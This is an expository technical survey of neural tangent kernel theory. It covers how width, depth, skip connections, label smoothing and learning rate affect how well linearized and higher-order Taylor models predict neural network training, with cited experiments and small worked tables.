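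When the weights change, second derivatives capture the part of the error that comes from pairs of layers changing together, because the output within one activation region is a product of weights from different layers. They miss the error from units that switch on or off.

According to earlier work cited in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. More regions mean more boundaries where the gradient jumps, so a gradient may stay valid over a shorter distance in a deep network.

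Balduzzi and colleagues computed the derivative of the output in randomly initialized networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units per hidden layer. They did this at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. In a 24-layer network, it closely resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next. The derivative at one input is then almost useless for predicting the derivative a small step away, so a linear prediction is reliable only over a tiny distance.

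In the shallow network, the slope follows a random walk, so it drifts by an amount roughly proportional to the square root of the distance. The error accumulates this drift along the path, so its typical size grows as the distance to the power 1.5. This is slower than the quadratic growth seen in smooth functions, because the jumps in slope have random signs and partly cancel.

The accompanying theorem applies to two inputs that each activate half the units in every layer, with a quarter of the units active for both, as if independent coin flips decided which units were active. The derivative of the output with respect to a unit L layers below it is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if all its units are active. A fraction (1/2)^L of the paths is active for one input, and a fraction (1/4)^L is active for both. Because different paths have uncorrelated weights,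 the correlation between the two inputs' gradients is the second fraction divided by the first, or 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Nearby inputs share more active units than the theorem assumes, so the evidence about them comes from the one-dimensional measurements. The assumption also depends on batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input to zero mean and unit variance over a batch of examples. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without batch normalization, the share of jointly active units rose with depth until units in layer 50 were either always on or always off. Such a unit is linear on those inputs and adds no switching error.

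Skip connections slow the loss of correlation because each layer adds its result to an unchanged copy of its input, so part of the gradient bypasses the switching units. With skip connections alone, the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls with depth L as (3/4)^L. Adding batch normalization slows the fall to approximately 1/(β√L), where β is a constant that scales down each layer's contribution. For a network of 100 layers with both, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 at β = 0.1 and 0.1 at β = 1. Without skip connections, it is indistinguishable from zero. In 50-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they found that gradients for different images kept a visible structure with skip connections and lost it without them.

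These results also matter for weight changes, because changing a weight in an early layer changes that layer's output, which is the input to the later layers. If the later layers have shattered gradients, a small change in the early weight can reverse its predicted effect.

The theory and most of the measurements describe networks before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but did not establish how. They showed that removing it at the start makes deep networks easier to train. Their method pairs each unit with a mirror image, so that the two sum to a linear function until training separates them. Networks of up to 198 layers initialized this way, without skip connections, performed about as well as networks with skip connections. An ordinary ReLU network of that depth did worse than a purely linear model.

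### Why width makes a network more linear

Width works against depth. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer of m units and a single input:

f(x; w) = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ x).

Here σ is a smooth activation function such as tanh, each vᵢ is fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the wᵢ. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) use this example in *On the linearity of large non-linear models* before they turn to deep networks. The factor 1/√m keeps the starting output about the same size at every width, since a sum of m terms with random signs grows as √m.

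The first derivative with respect to wᵢ is

(1/√m) vᵢ σ′(wᵢ x) x.

Each of the m derivatives has size 1/√m, so its square has size 1/m. The sum of the m squares, and therefore the length of the gradient, doesn't depend on m.

The second derivative with respect to wᵢ is

(1/√m) vᵢ σ″(wᵢ x) x².

The second derivative with respect to each wᵢ also has size 1/√m. The mixed second derivatives are all zero because each wᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, so the Hessian is diagonal. Its largest curvature is therefore its largest diagonal entry, which has size 1/√m. This curvature comes from a single unit, whereas the squares of the first derivatives add up over all the units.

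If the weights move a distance R, the first-order term can be as large as a constant times R. By the remainder bound, the error is at most a constant times R²/√m, so for a fixed R the error goes to zero as the width m grows.

Suppose, for example, that every wᵢ is 0.5, every vᵢ is 1, x is 1 and σ is tanh. If all the weights are raised equally so that R = 1, each weight increases by 1/√m.

| Width m | Predicted change | Actual change | Remainder |
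|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.786 | 0.443 | −0.343 |
| 100 | 0.786 | 0.749 | −0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.786 | 0.783 | −0.0036 |

Each hundredfold increase in width cuts the remainder about tenfold. The error falls faster if half of the vᵢ are −1 and the weights move a distance of 1 along the gradient, because the second-order contributions of the two halves cancel. The remainder is then −0.0009 at a width of 100 and shrinks as 1/m. Bai and colleagues prove that each extra order in the expansion reduces the error by about another factor of √m.

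Wide networks are close to linear because their curvature falls as width grows. A common explanation, suggested by the name "lazy training", is that the weights barely move, but Liu and colleagues point out that this depends on how one measures the movement. Each of the m weights moves by about 1/√m, so the total Euclidean distance stays about the same as the network widens. It can't shrink to zero, because the gradient has a fixed length and training still has to move the output to its target. The remainder bound contains this total distance, so small movements of individual weights can't account for the linearity.

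Small curvature is not the only way to obtain lazy training. To move an output a distance A to its target, the weights must travel about A / ‖∇f‖, where ∇f is the gradient of the output. Putting this distance into the remainder bound and dividing by A gives a relative error of roughly

½ · A · ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖².

In the small network with v fixed at 2, this formula gives an error of 2.2 percent for a target of 1, close to the measured 2.4 percent. For a target of 1.5, it gives 17 percent, but the measured error is 29 percent because higher-order terms matter more over the longer step.

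Apart from the factor ½, this is the criterion for lazy training that Liu and colleagues take from earlier work. One can satisfy it by making A small, for example by starting from an output of zero and multiplying the model by a large constant, which has the same effect as shrinking the targets. In the wide networks of the original NTK theory, the ratio ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖² shrinks rather than A.

### When a wide network is not linear

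Liu and colleagues generalize this reasoning by showing that the NTK stays constant as the weights change if and only if the output is linear in the weights, and stays nearly constant if the Hessian is small. If the largest curvature is below some value throughout a ball of radius R around the starting weights, the kernel changes by at most a constant times that value times R. For networks of fixed depth with wide hidden layers and no activation function on the output, they prove that the curvature falls as 1/√m, apart from logarithmic factors, while the gradient stays about the same size. The result holds in a ball of any fixed radius once the network is wide enough.

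The proof for deep networks, like the one-layer example, uses the fact that the gradient depends on the combined effect of all the units in a layer, while the Hessian depends on the largest effect of any single unit. In a wide layer, no single unit has much effect on the output.

An activation function on the output breaks the result. If f is a nearly linear wide network and the model's output is g(f) for some curved function g, the second derivatives of the output are

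g′(f) H + g″(f) ∇f ∇fᵀ.

As width grows, the first part shrinks along with H, but the second part, which has size |g″(f)| ‖∇f‖², does not. The NTK of such a model therefore changes during training at any width, even though each weight moves only slightly.

The result also fails when a wide network has a narrow layer in the middle, even if that layer is linear. If the layer has a single unit, everything that reaches the output passes through it, so its effect can't be small. Weights before the unit change its value, and weights after it change how the output responds to that value. These two effects multiply, as w and v do in the small network, and widening the other layers doesn't remove the product.

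A network can train successfully even when a linear approximation of it is inaccurate. Liu and colleagues construct wide networks with a nonlinear output for which gradient descent provably reaches a good solution even though the kernel moves far from its starting value.

### Depth relative to width

The results so far hold the depth fixed while the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow, for fully connected ReLU networks with random starting weights. For a network with depth L and width m, they calculate how much the kernel K(x, x) varies from one random start to another. The average of its square, divided by the square of its average, is

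exp(5L/m),

up to constant factors. For 10 layers of width 1,000 this is 1.05, and for 100 layers of width 100 it is about 148. Making a network wider doesn't make its kernel predictable if the depth grows in proportion.

The kernel also moves during training. After one step of gradient descent on a single example with a squared-error loss, the average relative change in the kernel, per unit of learning rate, is about

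L² / (m n₀) · exp(5L/m),

where n₀ is the number of inputs. With m = 1,000 and n₀ = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, going from 10 to 100 layers makes this expression about 157 times larger.

Part of that increase comes from larger changes in the output. The average kernel is proportional to depth, so the same learning rate changes the output of a 100-layer network ten times as much as that of a 10-layer network. If the learning rate is lowered to compensate, the kernel still changes about 16 times as much in the deeper network. For a fixed change in output, the change in the kernel scales with the ratio of depth to width, multiplied by the exponential of five times that ratio.

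When the layers differ in width, the sum of 1/width over the layers replaces L/m. One layer of width 10 adds as much to this sum as 100 layers of width 1,000, which fits the finding that one narrow layer can spoil the linearity of an otherwise wide network.

Hanin and Nica analyze only the start of training, and only the kernel's value when both inputs are the same. They also note that training becomes numerically unstable in these networks unless the depth-to-width ratio L/m is fairly small, and that typical convolutional networks are much wider than deep. Networks that train well therefore probably have a small but nonzero ratio.

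*Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams* (Guillen, Misof and Gerken, 2025) uses a diagram method from particle physics to calculate the leading finite-width corrections to the kernel's statistics. The results match randomly sampled networks at widths of about 20 and above, so the theory is useful for these statistics well short of infinite width. For ReLU, the paper proves that the corrections to the kernel's average vanish when the two inputs are the same. Hanin and Nica's formula for the average of K(x, x) also doesn't depend on width. Individual networks can still differ greatly from one another, so this result doesn't make a deep, narrow network predictable.

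If each layer's contribution is small enough, the output of a network with skip connections can approach the same limit however its width m and depth L grow together. Zhang and Hayou (2026) prove this in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* for networks without activation functions in which each layer adds 1/√L times its result to its input. The proof covers any fixed number of training steps with gradient clipping, which caps the length of each update. The output's distance from the limit is at most a constant times 1/√m + 1/√L.

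Let η be the learning rate, y the target, and q the squared length of the input divided by its dimension. After one unclipped step, the output moves from 0 to η · y · q · e in the limit, where e ≈ 2.718. The squared length of the gradient tends to q · e, so the first-order prediction, which is η · y times that squared length, is exact in the limit. This agreement depends on the output starting at zero. It may not hold at later steps, and the proof doesn't cover networks with activation functions.

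Zhang and Hayou found that, without clipping, the average squared output after one step grows without limit as depth increases at any fixed width, even though the output of almost every network stays close to a finite value. A few random initializations receive enormous first updates and dominate the average. For very deep networks, the average squared error over initializations can therefore be very large even when the typical error is small, so the median is a safer summary.

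### Why classifiers leave the linear regime

Width reduces the curvature within a fixed distance of the starting weights, so the linear approximation is reliable only if the weights stay within that distance. With a squared-error loss they do, because the outputs only have to reach finite targets. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the right class. The target probability is 1, which no finite logit can produce. With two classes and a single logit, a loss of 0.01 requires a logit of about 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 requires about 9.2. Unregularized training on separable data therefore pushes the logits towards infinity, and the weights move further and further to produce them. At any finite width, the weights eventually leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

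Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that two changes to training prevent this. The first is a penalty on the squared distance between the weights and their starting values, unlike ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The second is label smoothing, which replaces the target of 1 with a smaller probability and gives every other class a positive one. With targets of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal logit is 2.2, so training can stop there. In both cases, the difference between the real network and a separately trained linearized network stays below a constant times (log m)^c / √m throughout training, where c depends on the architecture. Under label smoothing with ordinary softmax, this bound applies after subtracting the mean logit.

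The proof applies to the logits and treats the softmax as part of the loss, which avoids the nonlinear output layer that Liu and colleagues showed to be a problem. Applying the exact softmax to the linearized logits also gives probabilities close to those of the real network, but this closeness is not guaranteed when the probabilities are linearized directly.

Plenk and colleagues tracked the kernel at three inputs while training a four-layer network to tell odd from even MNIST digits. With targets of exactly 0 and 1, the kernel diverged. With label smoothing, it settled at a value clearly different from its starting one. With a distance penalty of strength 0.01, it stayed almost constant even at a fairly small width. The theory accounts for the larger change under label smoothing, because the proof requires a wider network when the loss is flatter. Tracking the kernel at three inputs doesn't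 measure how closely the linearized network's predictions matched the real network's.

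## Does a network linearized at initialization predict the result of training?

A network linearized at its random starting weights predicts the result of training well if the network is very wide and the learning rate is small. It predicts badly for image classifiers with ordinary widths and learning rates. On CIFAR-10, the linearized versions of four such networks were 36 to 40 percentage points less accurate after training than the networks themselves. The main experiments, most of which are separate-training tests, date from 2019 to 2021 and used small image classifiers.

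### Very wide networks with small learning rates

In 2018, Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK stays constant during training at infinite width. Their proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another and treats training as continuous, with an infinitely small learning rate. As stated in *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019), the result also holds only up to a training time fixed in advance.

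Lee and colleagues removed these conditions for squared-error loss. In their theorem, all hidden layers share a width m and grow together, and training takes steps of finite size. The learning rate must be below 2 / (λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs. With high probability, the outputs of the real and linearized networks then differ by at most a constant times 1/√m throughout training.

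The linearized network's output after training for a time t has a closed form:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηKt)) (Y − f₀(X)).

Here X and Y are the training inputs and targets, f₀ is the starting output, η is the learning rate, and K on its own is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the training set. The error along a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), so it shrinks faster when λ is larger.

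For the small network with v fixed at 2, trained on x = 1 with a target of 1.5, the kernel is 2.474 between x = 1 and itself and 2.642 between x = 2 and x = 1. The formula gives the output at x = 2 after long training as 1.523 + (2.642 / 2.474) · (1.5 − 0.924) = 2.14, the same value that training the linearized network gave earlier.

Lee and colleagues compared real and linearized networks in several settings, including these four.

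| Network | Width | Training data | Loss | Batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared error | Full |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared error | Full |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 | 50,000 MNIST digits | Cross-entropy | 64 examples |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared error | 8 examples |

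In each case, the plotted outputs and losses of the two models match closely, as do individual weights in the five-layer network. Lee and colleagues show this agreement as curves and don't give a summary number for the relative error.

The learning rates were small. The five-layer network used a rate of 0.01 under the NTK parameterization, which moves the usual width-dependent scaling of the starting weights into the network's formula. This allows the learning rate to be larger by a factor of the width, so 0.01 at width 2,048 corresponds to about 0.000005 under the standard parameterization.

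The kernel changed even less than the theorem requires. In three-layer networks trained on 128 MNIST digits, its relative change fell roughly as 1/m. The difference between a finite network's starting kernel and the infinite-width kernel is larger, on the order of 1/√m. Predictions from the network's own starting kernel were therefore more accurate than those from the infinite-width kernel.

The error between the two models fell with width but grew with the size of the training set, which Lee and colleagues varied from 32 to 4,096 examples. A width sufficient for a few hundred images may therefore be too small for a full dataset. With cross-entropy, the logits kept growing late in training, and the two models drifted far apart if they had separated early. The theory by Plenk and colleagues explains this drift.

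Close agreement also came with lower accuracy in the real network. Bai and colleagues, citing Lee and colleagues, put the best documented accuracy of a finite-width linearized network on CIFAR-10 at about 65 percent. The real network reached only about 70 percent under the same settings, while similar networks exceed 90 percent with standard training.

### Lazy training without width

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that essentially any model, wide or not, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

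The previous section's estimate of the relative error is ½ · A · ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖², where A is the output change that training has to produce. If the model is α · f, then f only has to change by A/α, so the error falls in proportion to 1/α. The kernel grows by a factor of α², so the learning rate has to be divided by α² to keep training speed the same.

The effect occurs in the small network with a single hidden unit. With v fixed at 2 and x at 1, we subtract the starting output of 0.924 and train w until the output, scaled by α, has risen by 0.5. For the resulting weight change, the first-order approximation overestimates the rise in output by 23 percent at α = 1, 1.5 percent at α = 10 and 0.15 percent at α = 100.

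The size of the starting weights can play the role of α. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network from random weights with standard deviation τ and found lazy training when τ was large. If such a network has no biases, multiplying all its weights by τ multiplies the gradient by τ and leaves the second derivatives unchanged, so the ratio ‖H‖ / ‖∇f‖² falls as 1/τ². The starting output must still be near zero, because it would otherwise grow as τ².

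Scale can also cancel the benefit of width. If a network with one hidden layer divides the sum over its m units by m instead of √m, the curvature and the squared gradient both fall as 1/m. Their ratio stays constant, so widening the network doesn't make it lazy. Researchers use this scaling, called the mean-field limit, to study wide networks whose weights move significantly.

### Adding higher-order terms

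For networks of ordinary width and scale, one possible correction is to keep more terms of the Taylor series. Bai and colleagues call this Taylorized training. Their model of order k is

f⁽ᵏ⁾(x; θ₀ + Δ) = f(x; θ₀) + Σⱼ (1/j!) Dʲf(x; θ₀)[Δ, …, Δ], for j from 1 to k.

Dʲf is the array of all j-th derivatives with respect to the weights, and the brackets mean that it is multiplied j times by Δ. At k = 1 this is the linearized network. Training adjusts Δ by gradient descent, as it does for the real network.

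The derivative arrays are too large to compute directly. The smallest network in the experiments has 447,000 weights, so its second derivatives would fill about 200 billion entries for a single logit. The model needs only the derivatives in the direction Δ, which are ordinary derivatives of

φ(r) = f(x; θ₀ + rΔ)

at r = 0. A Jacobian-vector product computes φ′. Applying a second Jacobian-vector product to that computation gives φ″, and further nesting gives the higher derivatives.

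The table shows the predictions for the small network with w = 0.5, v = 2 and x = 1, when w rises and v falls by the same amount.

| Step | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.177 | 0.199 | 0.225 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 1.111 | −0.403 | −0.228 | 0.196 | −0.019 |
| 2 | 2.222 | −3.832 | −2.431 | 4.345 | −0.924 |

At a step of 0.5, each added term improves the prediction. At a step of 1, the fourth-order prediction is slightly worse than the third-order one, and at a step of 2 it is the worst of the four. Adding terms is only sure to improve the prediction close to the starting point, and Bai and colleagues note that they had no guarantee it would do so across a full training run.

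They tested four networks on CIFAR-10: two four-layer convolutional networks (CNNs) with 128 and 512 channels, and two 16-layer wide residual networks. All used the standard parameterization, cross-entropy loss and the largest initial learning rate at which the real network trained stably. Each approximate model had the same starting weights, batches, image augmentation and learning-rate schedule as the real network it approximated. Test accuracies were as follows.

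| Model | Thin CNN | Thick CNN | Thin residual | Thick residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized | 41.3% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 55.3% |
| Order 2 | 61.6% | 70.1% | 65.8% | 71.7% |
| Order 3 | 69.3% | 75.3% | 72.6% | 76.9% |
| Order 4 | 71.8% | 76.2% | 75.6% | 78.7% |
| Real network | 81.6% | 85.9% | 88.1% | 91.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the second-order term. On the thin CNN, it adds 20 points to the linearized model's accuracy, while the fourth-order term adds only 2.5. The fourth-order models are still 10 to 13 points below the real networks. Making the CNN four times as wide narrows the gap between the linearized and the real network only from 40 points to 37, so width helps much less here than in the experiments with small learning rates.

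Bai and colleagues also compared how the logits changed in the real thin CNN and in its third- and fourth-order models. The real network's logit changes had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with those of both models throughout training, but as shown earlier, a cosine of 0.8 leaves 60 percent of the norm unexplained. For a second experiment, with a constant learning rate of 0.1, they report exact values after 80 epochs (passes through the training data).

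| Model of the thin CNN | Cosine of logit changes | Unexplained share of the norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearized | 0.618 | 79% | 45.5% |
| Order 2 | 0.782 | 62% | 64.6% |
| Order 3 | 0.823 | 57% | 70.5% |
| Order 4 | 0.828 | 56% | 71.2% |

The real network reached 79.0 percent in this experiment. The fourth-order model clearly improves on the linearized one, but it leaves more than half of the norm of the logit change unexplained, and its last term barely reduces the unexplained part.

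These cosines compare Taylor models and a real network that were trained separately, so they don't measure how well the Taylor series predicts the effect of the real weight change. The Taylor models' weight changes were nearly perpendicular to the real one, with a cosine of 0.03 for the linearized model and 0.08 for the fourth-order model. Higher-order models did match the real network better in how far each layer's weights moved.

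For the linearized thin CNN, the NTK parameterization improved the approximation but a lower learning rate did not, although Bai and colleagues report that either change improves it dramatically. Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 left the linearized model's logit cosine after 100 epochs at 0.60, while the fourth-order model's rose from 0.87 to 0.93. Switching to the NTK parameterization at a rate of 0.1 raised the linearized model's cosine to 0.92, but the real network then reached only 33 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent under the standard parameterization. As in the experiments by Lee and colleagues, linearization worked best on a network that had learned relatively little.

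Bai and colleagues' theorem on higher orders, mentioned earlier, bounds the difference in outputs and weights by a constant times m^(−k/2). It covers only networks with one hidden layer of m smooth units, with only the first layer trained, and assumes a squared-error loss and continuous-time training under the NTK parameterization. The bound holds only up to a fixed training time, and its constant may grow exponentially with that time.

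The experiments fall far outside these conditions. If the error had followed the theorem's rate with equal constants, going from first to fourth order at a width of 128 would have cut it by a factor of about 1,400, but the unexplained share of the norm fell only from 79 to 56 percent. The theorem may describe the start of training, as Bai and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't explain the results at the end.

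### How the kernel changes during training

Another possible correction is to keep the first-order approximation but linearize later in training. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) measured how the NTK changes during training and how well a linearized network performs when it starts from partly trained weights. Their main experiments used ResNet20, a 20-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

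The distance between two kernels here is one minus the cosine similarity of their matrices, so it ignores changes in overall size. The kernel changed very quickly in the first few epochs and then at a slower, roughly constant rate. It kept changing even with a constant learning rate, which shows that the usual cuts in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

Fort and colleagues trained a nonlinear network for some number of epochs, linearized it at the weights it had reached, and then trained the linearized model. Linearizing after three or four epochs instead of at initialization cut the linearized model's test error by at least a factor of three. A model linearized after 30 to 90 epochs essentially matched the accuracy of a nonlinear network trained for the full 200.

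Models linearized later in training look somewhat better as predictions than they are, for two reasons. Fort and colleagues stopped the linearized training at the lowest test error, which requires test labels that wouldn't be available for a real prediction. A model linearized after 60 epochs also starts from the outputs of a network that has already learned a great deal, so the new kernel accounts for only part of its accuracy.

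Finite width and a large learning rate can both cause a real network to depart from its linearization. To separate these two causes, Fort and colleagues also continued training the real network at a learning rate of 0.001, the rate used for the linearized model. Even when training switched to this rate in the first few epochs, the real network ended with clearly lower error than the linearized model, so a large learning rate can't explain the whole gap. The comparison is not quite even, because the real network had up to 1,000 epochs to converge and the linearized model had 200.

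The result of training also depends on the order of the batches, especially in the early epochs, which limits what any method can predict from the starting weights alone. Fort and colleagues copied a network partway through training, then trained the two copies on different random batches. Copies made very early ended up in separate low-error regions of weight space, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them. When the copies were made after the first two or three epochs, the barrier almost disappeared and their predictions were more alike.

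This sensitivity may explain part of the mismatch that Bai and colleagues measured. They gave the real and approximate models the same batches, but small differences early in training could still grow. Comparing two real networks trained with different batches would show how much disagreement to expect without approximation, but Bai and colleagues don't report this comparison.

Even when a network is linearized later in training, the linearized model's weights may not work in the real network. When Fort and colleagues put them back into a wide residual network, its accuracy did not improve, even though the linearized model had become more accurate. Their second-order expansions of ResNet20 had lower error than the linearized models at every starting epoch, but also needed some ordinary training before they performed well.

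### What the linearized network can still predict

A linearized network may show which tasks are harder to learn even if it predicts the wrong accuracy. *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) tested this with a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the small convolutional network LeNet, and ResNet18.

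Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues constructed tasks from the eigenvectors of the kernel at initialization. In the closed form for linearized training, patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned faster, so the eigenvalues predict the tasks' order of difficulty. For each task, they labelled every CIFAR-10 image as positive or negative according to the sign of its entry in the eigenvector. All the tasks used the same images and differed only in their labels.

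The predicted order held for both the real and the linearized networks. As the eigenvalue decreased, validation accuracy fell, and the real networks needed more training steps and larger weight changes to fit the labels. But the linearized networks were considerably more accurate than the real ones on these tasks. This reverses the result on ordinary image classification, perhaps because the labels were built from the linearized network's kernel.

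For other tasks, one can predict difficulty from the alignment between the labels and the kernel:

alignment = ‖ average over x of y(x) ∇f(x) ‖²,

where y(x) is the label, 1 or −1, and ∇f(x) is the gradient of the starting output with respect to the weights. The alignment is large if a single weight change raises the output on most positive examples and lowers it on most negative ones.

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used this measure to rank tasks in which a flat boundary separates two classes of artificial data. The class signal lay in a different input direction in each task. The convolutional networks were more accurate on the tasks with higher alignment, as predicted. This time the real networks did much better than their linearized versions, so the measure can rank tasks correctly without predicting which of the two models will be more accurate.

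The size of the training set also matters. On a more natural task, separating the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, some of the real networks were much more accurate than their linearized versions, but mostly when the training set was large. With few examples, a network can fit the labels without moving far from its starting weights, which keeps the approximation error small. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the error grows with dataset size.

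The ranking fails when it is used to compare architectures. For the same five-against-five task, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured how much of the label pattern lay along the kernel's top 50 eigenvectors.

| Network | Share before training | Share after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

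The share before training ranks the three networks in the reverse order of their accuracy. The share after training ranks them correctly, but it can only be measured once the networks are trained. Three networks are too few to establish a general rule, and the first two barely differ at the start. Still, the evidence supports using the starting kernel to rank tasks for one network, but not to choose between networks.

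Training increases the kernel's alignment with the training task far more than with other tasks. This greater alignment explains why real networks fit their training labels so quickly, but it does not always make them more accurate on new inputs. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained ResNet18 on labels from the 400th eigenvector, then built a linearized model with the trained network's kernel. This model fitted the training labels much faster than a linearized model with the starting kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower than that model's and close to the real network's.

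This result is compatible with the finding by Fort and colleagues that later linearization improves accuracy, because in both cases the later kernel brought the linearized model closer to the real network's result. That raised accuracy on ordinary images, where the real network did better than its linearization at initialization, and lowered it on the eigenvector labels, where the real network did worse.

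Some of the measured gaps may come from batch normalization. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues linearized ResNet18, they fixed the normalization values at the start, which effectively switched off normalization in the linearized model only. This can't be the whole explanation, because Fort and colleagues also found an early advantage for real networks without batch normalization.

### Does the linearized network train to its limit?

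Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that linearized networks took much longer than real networks to fit the training data, so their low accuracy could also be due to unfinished training. When they doubled the training time to 200 epochs on the five-against-five task, the real networks were still significantly more accurate.

The 2026 paper *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* gives stronger evidence of this slowness, although on a different kind of problem, approximating a smooth function of two variables. Ordinary training stalled at a mean squared test error of about 10⁻⁶. The paper's method solves directly for a corrected linearized model within a limited set of directions, and that model reached an error of nearly 10⁻¹².

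Standard optimizers could not reach this accuracy on the same linearized problem, even with up to a million iterations. The problem has no local minima to get stuck in, so the paper attributes the failure mainly to poor conditioning, meaning a very wide range of eigenvalues. Under the closed-form solution for linearized training, an error pattern with an eigenvalue a million times smaller takes a million times longer to shrink.

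These results suggest that the linearized thin CNN might exceed 41.3 percent accuracy with a better solver, although fitting the training labels more exactly doesn't guarantee higher test accuracy. The 41.3 percent figure is still the right one for judging the prediction, because the question is what the real network does under the same training schedule.

The 2026 paper also gives evidence that linearizing later works better. On the Burgers equation, a standard test problem from fluid dynamics, models linearized at trained weights reached substantially lower errors than models linearized at random ones. Linearizing at random weights already allowed a wide range of corrections to the prediction, but training improved both the starting prediction and the accuracy the linearized model could reach.

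## Is the approximation accurate over a single training step?

At low learning rates, a single training step is usually small enough for the first-order approximation to predict the change in a network's outputs well. The approximation predicts the change in the loss less reliably, and that prediction can fail completely at learning rates that work in practice.

Accurate single steps also offer another way to approximate a whole training run. Instead of expanding once at the starting weights, one can expand again after every step and add up the predicted changes:

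f̃(x) = f(x; θ₀) + Σₜ Jₜ₋₁(x) Δθₜ, for t from 1 to T.

Δθₜ is the weight change at step t, and Jₜ₋₁(x) is the Jacobian at the weights just before that step. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) calls this the telescoping model.

### Why more expansions reduce the error

By the remainder bound, the error of one step is at most ½ M ‖Δθₜ‖², where M is the largest curvature along the way. Suppose that T equal steps cover a fixed path of length S. Each step has an error of at most ½ M (S/T)², so the total is at most

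T · ½ M (S/T)² = ½ M S² / T.

With ten times as many steps, each step's error is a hundred times smaller, so the total error falls tenfold.

In the small network v · tanh(w · x), raising w from 0.5 to 1.5 and lowering v from 2 to 1 gave the worst prediction in the first table. The table below shows the same move divided into equal steps.

| Expansions | Predicted change | Actual change | Remainder |
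|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1108 | −0.0191 | −1.1299 |
| 10 | 0.0746 | −0.0191 | −0.0937 |
| 100 | −0.0099 | −0.0191 | −0.0092 |
| 1,000 | −0.0182 | −0.0191 | −0.0009 |

The bound assumes a smooth activation function, but ReLU networks should behave similarly. Halving the step roughly halves both the number of points it crosses where a unit switches on or off and the distance it continues past each one.

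The error falls as 1/T only if the path stays the same and the steps get shorter. Training for longer at the same learning rate adds steps without shortening them, so the errors can build up.

The telescoping model can forecast only the next training step, since the current weights and the next batch determine Δθ. Forecasting further would require the weights at later steps, and finding those means running the training, after which the network's outputs can be computed exactly. For a finished run, the model shows how each step and each training example contributed to the final output.

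### The error measured over a training run

Jeffares and colleagues tested the telescoping model on a three-layer ReLU network with 200 units per layer. They trained the network for 5,000 steps with a squared-error loss to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, using 1,000 MNIST images. At regular points in training, they compared the network's outputs with those of the telescoping model and of a single expansion at initialization, averaging the absolute error over 1,000 test images.

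Jeffares and colleagues describe the telescoping model's error at small learning rates as negligible and orders of magnitude below that of the single expansion. They plot the errors but don't give a relative error. The telescoping model's test accuracy looked the same as the real network's, while later in training the single expansion's accuracy differed substantially. The same pattern held when they added momentum, weight decay or a sigmoid on the output. Both approximations use the real network's weight changes, so this is a same-displacement test.

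The approximation's error grew with the learning rate, and AdamW needed a smaller learning rate than plain gradient descent to keep the approximation accurate. AdamW is a version of Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. In Adam's first step, almost every weight moves by about the learning rate, however small its gradient. With 50,000 weights and a learning rate of 0.001, the whole step has length 0.22. At the same learning rate, plain gradient descent with a gradient of length 1 takes a step of length 0.001. The remainder bound grows with the square of the step length, so it is 50,000 times larger for Adam.

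The need for small steps can change the behavior being studied. Jeffares and colleagues used the telescoping model to study grokking, in which test accuracy improves long after a network has fitted its training data. They repeated an earlier MNIST experiment that used unusually large starting weights, but had to cut its learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 and raise the rate gradually over the first 100 batches. Otherwise, the approximation became unstable early in training. At the lower rate, the network took longer to fit the training data, so the grokking looked less extreme.

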